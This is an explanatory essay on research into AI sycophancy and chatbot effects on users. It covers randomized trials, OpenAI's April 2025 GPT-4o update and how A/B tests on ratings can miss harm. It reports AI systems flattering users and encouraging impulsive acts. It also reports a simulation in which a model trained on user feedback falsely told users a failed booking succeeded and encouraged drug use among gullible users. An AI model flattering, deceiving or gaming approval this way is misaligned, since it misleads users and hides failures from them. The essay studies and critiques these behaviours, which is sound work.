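The experiments were unlikely to reveal an effect of sycophancy on what people think or write. The benchmark used questions with right answers, while the discussions were about matters of opinion. The writing task was a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, which most people can write acceptably without much help. Only about 50 people used each version of the assistant. Still, the experiments show that a large difference in benchmark scores does not necessarily produce a visible difference in what people think or write.

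People did notice the accuracy-first version and liked it less, rating its respectfulness 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one. The instructions changed both how much the assistant agreed and how it spoke, so it isn't clear which change people disliked.

### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

None of these experiments can show whether people would be better off without the assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions made with and without a chatbot in an online experiment with 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to no chat, about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or about three minutes with one prompted to make them feel confident in their leaning.

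If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean, chatting with an AI assistant should move people who lean in opposite directions further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted this.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, the views of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than without a chat. On questions with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 SD. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought people's views together less, but it didn't drive them apart compared with no chat.

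This is probably because 38% of the considerations still went against the user's leaning, and people may not have thought of those themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, just as the nurse could treat a yes as weak evidence. This fits the finding that advice brought people who used AI at least weekly closer together than it brought those who used it less.

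This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' findings, because the two teams measured different things. More sycophancy made the advice worse in both sets of experiments, but sycophantic advice can still be better than none. That may not hold for a family quarrel, because people have more reason to defend how they treated their sister than a savings decision they made a minute ago.

### Three weeks with an affirming assistant

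A single conversation can't show whether an assistant's affirmation changes how people feel about their friends. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five online studies of this question with 3,075 Americans. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o with different prompts.

In the first three studies, which were short, people said they wanted understanding and validation more from friends and family than from AI. But after discussing a personal situation, they felt more understood and validated by a sycophantic assistant than by a neutral one, though they didn't feel it gave them more useful information. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they also expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same situation (0.18 SD), and felt less need to talk about it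 further (0.26 SD).

The fourth study lasted three weeks and randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations each with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the fourth had no assistant. A second step removed any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies. The conversations covered topics where affirmation could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

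| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI, relative to friends and family, for advice | +0.19 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | −0.20 SD | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 SD | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 SD | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 SD | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 SD | No |

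People with the sycophantic assistant still preferred friends and family for advice, but only slightly. Satisfaction fell by 0.19 points on a 7-point scale, from 5.70 to 5.51. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effects this small can matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effects are real and last, but there are reasons for caution. Of the study's four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice changed. The researchers planned social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome. With around 340 people per group, the study could also have missed effects of up to about 0.15 SD, so the null results don't show that humility or time with others was unaffected.

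All of these outcomes are self-reported, which matters most for satisfaction. People with the sycophantic assistant spent about as much time with others as other participants did, and felt about as well understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think these people judged the same friends by a higher standard because the assistant made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did. That would be a loss to the user, but it's unclear whether it would last through a week without the assistant. The study also can't show whether their friends noticed anything.

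The group without an assistant is of limited use as a comparison, because the advice question was about the particular chatbot each person had been using. The two significant effects are therefore effects of adding affirmation to a neutral assistant, not of talking to an assistant.

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled assistants and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that it gave the most useful advice.

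Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain's participants didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly above the model without special instructions, which was already quite sycophantic. Together, these results suggest that people dislike an assistant that affirms them much less than current ones do, but gain little from one that affirms them more.

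### Heavy use and loneliness

The most quoted figures on chatbots and loneliness come from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They didn't vary how sycophantic the chatbot was.

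The assigned conditions made little difference. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the estimated effects of voice and of personal topics were all 0.04 or smaller. How long people chose to use the chatbot was more strongly related to the outcomes. Average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day, and people who used it longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable.

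This correlation comes from a randomized trial, but it doesn't establish causation. The researchers randomized the voice and the topic, while participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for what happened to them afterward. To learn what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomize the amount of use, for example by giving some people a daily limit.

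Even the small effects of voice don't come from a clean comparison. Fang and colleagues estimated them for people with equal usage time, but the assignment affected usage, which was 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Comparing people who used either one for six minutes a day therefore matches unusually keen text users with typical users of the engaging voice.

Loneliness also fell slightly over the month on average, but everyone had a chatbot, so this could have been the time of year.

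Following people for longer doesn't by itself rule out other causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study, reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less time with other people, which in turn predicts lower well-being. Repeated surveys help to show what came first, but losing a job could still lead someone to keep using an AI companion, see other people less and feel worse.

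### Trials of advice and companionship

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has helped run two large randomized trials with recruited UK adults. Neither trial varied sycophancy directly, but they show how much people act on what a chatbot tells them and how weeks of friendly conversation affect them.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of those who had discussed hobbies. Even when the advice was about something consequential, more than 60% said they had followed it.

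Following the advice didn't make participants better off than the control group. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse right after the chat (−0.09 on the study's well-being score), and at the follow-up the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The advice seems to have been mostly harmless, partly because a filter replaced the rare dangerous reply. A sycophantic assistant might therefore influence what people do as well as how they feel, but this trial doesn't show that. People were more likely to follow advice when the replies flattered them more, but the trial didn't randomize flattery, and people who seek compliments may differ in other ways.

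*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of companionship in which 2,028 people talked with an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to create five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and acted like a friend. The trait they varied is closer to warmth than to sycophancy, but it raises the same question of whether something people enjoy is good for them.

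On the first day, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. Over the whole month, people with friendly versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and afterward they reported 6 points more interest in having an AI companion. Their emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health did not detectably improve. A single-conversation test would have exaggerated how much people like a friendly chatbot and missed the growing attachment. Moderately friendly versions appealed to people most, as moderate affirmation also seems to.

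Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through people's behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Overall, people with friendly versions weren't significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones, so this test only weakly supports the self-reports of attachment.

A shorter trial at Google DeepMind is consistent with the shift in advice-seeking that Ibrahim and colleagues found. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. In two of the three groups, including the one with an ordinary chatbot, people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. There was no such decline in the third group, where the chatbot was given people's answers to a long questionnaire. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot,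 so it can't show that the conversations caused the decline in the other two groups.

### What a trial inside a live product would add

All of these trials used recruited participants, and nearly all the sycophancy trials used prompted models. Researchers told GPT-4o or another model to affirm or challenge people, and a model prompted this way may not resemble one that a company has trained and released. Researchers also decided how often people would talk to the model and usually chose the topics. These choices could exaggerate the harm, since Ibrahim and colleagues picked topics on which affirmation is risky. They could also hide harm, because real users bring their own quarrels, may return to the same chatbot for years, and include people who have nobody else to ask.

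Companies already change how affirming their assistants are. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users too much. A company could give a randomly chosen half of its users a version trained to affirm them less, so the trial wouldn't require giving anyone extra flattery. People would use the assistant as they normally do, for their own problems, and the trial could run for a year.

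A randomized field deployment could also be large enough to settle arguments about small effects. Detecting a difference of 0.20 SD four times out of five takes about 390 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD at the same rate takes about 6,300 per group. That many people are hard to recruit for a long study, but they are a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's users.

A larger trial wouldn't help if the company measured only ratings and return visits, because an affirming assistant does well on both. The company would also have to ask a sample of people from each half, including some who had stopped using the product, whether they had made up after a quarrel and whom they now turn to for advice. With everyone's consent, it could also ask the other person in the quarrel, which none of these trials did.

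## Misaligned helpfulness and what an A/B test measures

Misaligned helpfulness is help shaped to win approval or continued use, where this departs from the user's longer-term interests. For example, an assistant can flatter the user, give a long, confident answer when it should have asked a question, or leave out that a step failed. Sycophancy is the form that works by affirming the user, though some writers use the word for nearly the whole category. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, applies it to "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable".

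Misaligned helpfulness and incompetence produce different patterns of mistakes. A chatbot that doesn't know the tax rules will wrongly tell some people that they can claim a deduction and wrongly tell others that they can't. If nearly all of a chatbot's mistakes are in the user's favor, its training has probably pushed it toward answers people like.

Misaligned helpfulness also differs from deliberate deception. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan may do so only because training made praise more likely, without having produced any reasoning that the plan was bad.

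Companies rely on ratings and usage because people usually like things that help them. For example, someone may open a chatbot every day because it is teaching them Spanish. The hard part is noticing when high ratings and frequent use no longer mean that the assistant is helping.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

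OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the company scores a model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, changes to memory, and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

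The new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered areas such as math, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users in a small A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impression, and launched the new version.

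Users complained publicly almost at once. When one of them asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. That version also had the problem, judging by a statement from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

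OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when the A/B results look good.

OpenAI randomly gave the new version to some real users and not others, and correctly learned that those who got it liked it. The randomization was sound, but the test did not detect the harm because it measured approval, which the new reward signal had also trained the model to win.

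The offline tests failed because none of those OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, not because they were offline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Such a test would probably have caught an update this extreme. Complaints did catch it within days, but they only reveal harms that users notice.

Nobody has measured how much harm the update did, either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases are a strong reason to investigate, but they involve other versions of ChatGPT besides this short-lived one, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

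### When a rating can stand in for a later outcome

Let $Z$ be the version a user gets by chance (0 for old, 1 for new), $S$ a short-term measure such as a thumbs-up, and $Y$ the outcome the company ought to care about. An A/B test on ratings estimates the effect of $Z$ on $S$. The company can use it to work out the effect on $Y$ if the surrogate condition holds:

$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

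This means that once we know how someone rated the assistant, knowing which version they had tells us nothing more about how things turned out for them. A thumbs-up has to mean the same thing whichever version earned it. If it does, the effect on $Y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0] = (y_{up} - y_{other})(s_1 - s_0)$$

where $y_{up}$ and $y_{other}$ are the shares of good outcomes among people who did and didn't give a thumbs-up, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares who gave one to the new and old versions.

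Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to quit their jobs, and a year later a careers adviser judges whether each person decided well. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Old version | New version, if the condition holds | New version that flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who give a thumbs-up | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Good decisions among those users | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Good decisions among the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
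| Good decisions overall | 68% | 71% | 64% |

Based on the ratings, the company expects a gain of 3 points (30% of 10 points). If the new version earned its extra approval by telling people their plan was brave, the true effect is a loss of 4 points. The A/B test on ratings gives the same result in both cases.

Satisfied users make better decisions than dissatisfied ones in every column. So a company can't justify using ratings by showing that satisfied users make better decisions. It has to measure $Y$ for both versions, at least occasionally.

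The surrogate condition probably never holds exactly, but a company only needs $S$ and $Y$ to move in the same direction to choose the better version. For most changes they probably do, since fixing a bug makes people both happier and better off. The danger is greatest when the company trains the model on $S$, because training favors anything that raises $S$, including things that do nothing for $Y$ or lower it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats sycophancy as an example of models exploiting features that happened to go with reward in training. Earlier trials in which ratings and outcomes rose together are then a poor guide, because they tested versions that nobody had trained to raise ratings.

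*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a failure of this kind in Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to chat more but couldn't train on engagement directly, so it trained on scores from a reward model that predicts which responses people will find engaging. With version 12, the reward model scored the new responses higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a seven-day A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The test caught the problem because it measured engagement directly.

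If the aim is to benefit users, though, engagement is itself a proxy. Seven of the eight versions Meta tested after launch raised engagement, one of them by 19.4% per active user, but these tests can't show whether the extra chatting was good for anyone. The 19.4% figure also averages only over people who used the chatbot during the week, so a version that drove away occasional users could raise the average without anybody chatting more.

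### Training on what users reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations that training on user feedback can produce deception as well as misaligned helpfulness. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other models playing users. In one setting, users asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

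In another setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about things like drug use. Only 2% were gullible users who rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. After training, models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the safety scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

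Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback but doesn't measure how common that feedback is. Still, the 2% result is a problem for A/B tests that report averages. Suppose a new version lowers well-being by 0.5 SD in 2% of users and affects no one else. The average falls by 0.01 SD, and an 80% chance of detecting that drop requires about 157,000 people per group. If the company could identify the affected users before the trial and analyze them separately, it would need only about 63 of them per group.

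Real people's feedback seems to favor agreement less than this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices between responses, using an AI grader to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models' answers, voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values from people in five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference for agreement also came from cases where the user was right.

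But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in Chatbot Arena grew to 23 points. In the five-country data, it was slightly negative. So how much people reward unwarranted agreement seems to depend on who is judging and what the company asks them. Of these groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are perhaps the most similar to people who click a thumbs-up in an app.

Thumbs-up clicks can also be a misleading training signal when nobody wants flattery. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night. A model trained to predict clicks therefore gives pleasantries high scores. People also often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, which favors long answers over clarifying questions. Meta used these predictions only to help select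 training examples, rather than training on them directly.

Training without user clicks can produce a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions suppressed those values. They had picked values likely to cause this, so the result shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it usually is. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement more, by an average of 7 points across 14 models. An A/B test on people with little stored history might therefore understate how sycophantic an assistant becomes once it has a profile of them.

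### Better outcomes for product trials

A company that wanted to measure $Y$ has several options.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted performance | Ask a random sample of each group to do a short task without the assistant | Matters only for skills people need on their own |
| Decisions reviewed later | Have experts judge them without knowing which version the user had | Slow and expensive |
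| Delayed regret | Ask users weeks later whether they would do the same again | People may never discover that they chose badly |
| Welfare | Survey users about things like loneliness every few months | A chatbot is a small influence among many |

The right outcome measure depends on the suspected harm. A tutoring product needs tests that students take without the assistant. Regret is a reasonable measure for purchases, where people find out whether the thing works, but a bad one for quarrels. If a chatbot convinces a man that he was right to shout at his sister, he will regret it less, and the more sycophantic version will look better in the A/B test.

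Detecting harms that build up slowly also requires a long-run holdout group, such as a randomly chosen 1% of users who keep the old version for a year while everyone else gets the updates. The company can then compare any of these outcomes between the two groups. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so a year-long trial of each one would finish long after the company had replaced it. A holdout group instead measures the combined effect of all the updates, though it can't show which of them caused a harm. The company also has to keep running an old model and be ready to move people off it if it proves unsafe.

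In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the April update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is better than counting clicks, but people can be satisfied for a long time with something that is bad for them. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) estimates that the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o every day could be about 100,000 people. These users may have been right that it was good for them, or they may have become attached to being agreed with, and their satisfaction would be high in either case.

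A company could run a few long trials to check whether ratings still move in the same direction as the outcomes it cares about, and rely on ratings between trials. It would not have to wait a year before every launch, but it would need to repeat the check whenever it changed how it uses ratings in training.

### What OpenAI now measures in live tests

OpenAI now uses some A/B tests to count bad replies as well as to learn what people like. It reported sycophancy this way for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds emotional reliance, meaning replies that support an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers self-harm.

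| New model and type of bad reply | Offline tests, compared with the previous model | Live A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (main version), sycophancy | Score fell from 0.145 to 0.052 | Fell 69% for free users and 75% for paying users |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Possibly worse |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, self-harm | Significantly worse | No increase seen |

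This is progress, since a test like the one for GPT-5 would probably have stopped the April update. But it measures the chatbot's replies, not their effects on the people who read them. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If a similar grader produced the live figures, some of the improvement might come from the model learning to avoid what the grader penalizes, which would be another case of the surrogate problem.

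The disagreements between offline and live results are hard to interpret. OpenAI says its offline tests use conversations close to the worst case, while live tests measure ordinary use. Bad replies in sensitive conversations are so rare that the live estimates have wide error bars. If such replies made up 1 in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 replies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. An A/B test that finds no increase is therefore only mildly reassuring unless it is very large. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring GPT-5.6 after launch and investigate the discrepancy.

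OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) also defends tracking how often people come back. It argues that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, and that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. This is a fair argument for many uses, but return visits can also rise because the assistant has kept people from learning a skill. A student who never learned algebra because the chatbot did the homework will come back too, and will need the chatbot more than a student who learned it.

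Commercial pressure makes this worse. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

A reasonable objection to measuring welfare outcomes is that a company shouldn't decide what is good for its users. Someone may rightly prefer a quick answer over a lesson. A company could avoid much of this problem by asking a sample of new users what they want the assistant to help them do, such as pass an exam or get on better with a sister, and checking months later whether they did it. OpenAI's own standard is whether people did what they came to do, and this would measure it after the conversation is over.

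## How a field trial can mislead

A field trial can mislead even when it measures the right outcome and assigns people at random. At the University of Maryland, students got lower grades in courses with an AI tutor, although very few of them ever opened it. In another trial, so many programmers refused to work without AI that the researchers stopped trusting their estimate.

### The tutor that most students never opened

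By 2025 the University of Maryland had built a course chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant and was considering giving it to all 40,000 students. The provost asked for a study first, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). Instructors volunteered in response to notices such as the university's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized field deployment of a tutoring chatbot with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the fall of 2025. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that each instructor selected. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same course or similar ones, then randomly chose which instructors in each group got the chatbot. Students of the 15 instructors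 who got it could use it as much or as little as they liked.

A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, gives these effects for the groups in which everybody taught the same course.

| Outcome | Effect of access to the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Views of the course's web pages | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 SD |
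| Participation recorded on the site, such as quizzes and discussion posts | −0.90 SD |

Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, a drop that was only marginally significant (P < 0.10). Grades fell more than twice as much for students whose parents hadn't gone to college as for other students.

The effects reported in Maryland are very large. By comparison, the plain chatbot in Turkey lowered exam scores by about 0.2 SD, and students there had it in every practice session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the Maryland results are hard to believe because hardly anyone used the tool. The Maryland paper reports that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it. About 40% of those had a single session, so roughly 9% of students with access used it more than once. Most courses had almost no usage.

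Bartanen, an education professor, also objects to the word "tutoring". The chatbot gave direct answers by default. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students toward the answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term.

Low uptake is a common problem. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two randomized trials in which elementary schools set aside time for an AI literacy platform. Nearly half of the children left to use it on their own never did. Maryland is strange because it combines low uptake with a huge effect.

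### What the uptake implies

If the chatbot affected only the students who used it, dividing the intention-to-treat effect by uptake gives the average effect on a user. Let $Z$ be 1 for students whose instructor had the chatbot and 0 for the others, let $D$ be 1 for students who used it, and let $Y$ be the final grade in SDs. Then

$$\text{effect per user} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]}{P(D=1 \mid Z=1)} = \frac{-0.37}{0.15} \approx -2.5 \text{ SD}$$

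A loss of 2.5 SD would move an average student to about the bottom 1% of the class. It is more than ten times the loss in Turkey, even though many of these students had opened the chatbot only once. For participation, the same division gives a loss of 6 SD, which is hardly possible because the number of quizzes a student takes can't fall below zero.

The two numbers in the division come from different sets of students. The 0.37 is for sections of the same course, while the 15% is uptake among everyone with access. If uptake in the same-course sections was 30%, the loss per user would be 1.2 SD. Using figures for all courses in both places gives 0.29 divided by 0.15, or 1.9 SD, but none of these estimates is believable.

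The method itself is sound. In Oreopoulos and Low's Tennessee trial, assignment to the program raised math scores by up to 0.08 SD a year, and they estimated that a full year of active participation raised scores by 0.14 SD. That estimate is reasonable, partly because the students used the software during lessons they already attended.

The division depends on the assumption that having the chatbot in a course can change a student's grade only if that student uses it. Economists call this the exclusion restriction. Because the result is absurd, either this assumption is false or much of the 0.37 is due to something other than the chatbot.

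Even an extreme effect on users would leave most of the loss unexplained. If each user lost a full SD, the average would fall by 0.15 SD, and the remaining 0.22 SD would have to come from the 85% who never opened the chatbot, at about 0.26 SD each. L O L G O P (2026) reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a newsletter article about the trial, that grades did fall among students who never used the chatbot.

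Comparing users with non-users is an unreliable alternative to a randomized trial, because the two groups differ in ways that vary from place to place. In Maryland, students with the weakest high school grades were generally the most likely to use the chatbot, which would make it look harmful. Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied a math practice site with an AI tutor in Arizona, according to Barshay. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who did less, but they may have been more motivated, which would make the site look good.

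### Can a chatbot harm students who don't use it?

Liu, Sweet and colleagues attribute their results partly to "the broader AI environment", in a passage that Bartanen quotes. In L O L G O P's summary, an official chatbot on the course page made AI use seem more expected or permissible, which changed how students worked. A student who never clicked on the chatbot might still have taken it as permission to use ChatGPT.

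If this is right, the exclusion restriction fails, but the harm is real. The university would be right to care about it, because offering the chatbot to everyone would send them all the same message. The 0.37 would be a fair estimate of the offer's effect but a poor guide to the effect of the chatbot itself.

The homework scores count against this explanation. When students rely on ChatGPT, their homework usually improves even if their exams suffer, as happened in the Chinese school records. In Maryland the estimated effects on homework were null or negative, though missing submissions could have hidden a gain. The explanation also depends on many students still waiting for permission three years after ChatGPT's release.

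The instructors may have changed their teaching too. An instructor who expects a chatbot to answer questions might set fewer online activities or hold fewer review sessions. Chatbot users reported asking their instructors fewer questions than non-users in the same classes did, but there were too few users for this to lower a class's average by much.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to Bartanen. A week before his critique, Palmer's *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (2026) quoted Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of Liu and Sweet's co-authors, as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university is still holding back the wider rollout.

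### Why 2,379 students can be too few

A more mundane explanation is that the fifteen instructors who got the chatbot happened to differ from the fifteen who didn't. Some instructors grade more harshly than others. Some set an online quiz every week while others give two exams on paper, so their students' participation records will differ greatly whatever software they use.

Suppose researchers pair up 30 instructors and toss a coin to decide which instructor in each pair gets the chatbot. In six of the pairs, one instructor is a harsh grader whose grades run 1 SD below everyone else's. There is an 11% chance (7 in 64) that at least five of the six harsh graders get the chatbot. Grades in the chatbot group would then be at least 0.27 SD lower than in the other group, even if no student opened the chatbot.

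Statisticians measure this problem with the design effect. If each instructor has $m$ students, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in grades lies between instructors rather than among students of the same instructor, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of students by the design effect gives the number of independently randomized students who would provide the same precision. Maryland had about 79 students per instructor. The table, which assumes equal class sizes and no adjustment for earlier grades, shows how quickly precision falls.

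| Share of variation between instructors ($\rho$) | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent students | Smallest loss with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,379 | 0.11 SD |
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 484 | 0.25 SD |
| 0.10 | 8.8 | 269 | 0.34 SD |
| 0.20 | 16.7 | 143 | 0.47 SD |

Adding students to the same classes barely helps, because with 30 instructors and $\rho$ at 0.10, the equivalent number of independent students cannot exceed 300, however large the classes get. The researchers would need more instructors. Matching instructors who teach the same course helps by removing differences between courses, but it doesn't remove differences between graders. Matching also leaves fewer instructors in the same-course comparison that produced the 0.37.

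If the Maryland estimate, a loss of 0.29 SD across all courses, fell just short of significance at the usual 5% threshold, its standard error was about 0.15 to 0.18 SD, close to what the bottom row of the table implies. The 95% interval would then run from a loss of about 0.6 SD to roughly zero.

Noisy trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. With a standard error of 0.17 SD, only an estimate beyond about 0.33 SD counts as statistically significant. If the true loss were 0.1 SD, every statistically significant estimate of a loss would be more than three times the true size.

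The Maryland trial is weak evidence that offering the chatbot lowered grades, and almost no evidence about whether using it does. With 15% uptake, a 0.2 SD loss among users, as in Turkey, would have meant an average loss of 0.03 SD across everyone with access, far too small to detect in a trial with 30 instructors. The uptake figure is much firmer, and is reason enough not to rush the rollout.

### Comparing classes with their own past

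A harsh grader is usually harsh every year, so researchers can remove much of the effect of grading differences by comparing instructors with their own earlier classes. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, did this with 55 classes in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed AI tools for their own students, for example a practice exam generator or a simulated client who questions the students' reasoning. The researchers randomly assigned each class to get its tools immediately or a term later.

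The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' exam scores had changed from earlier terms. Students took the exams in person under supervision, so the scores measured unassisted performance. The tools raised scores by 0.32 SD, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The trial had 7,200 students, but the interval runs from a trivial gain to a very large one because whole classes were randomized rather than individual students.

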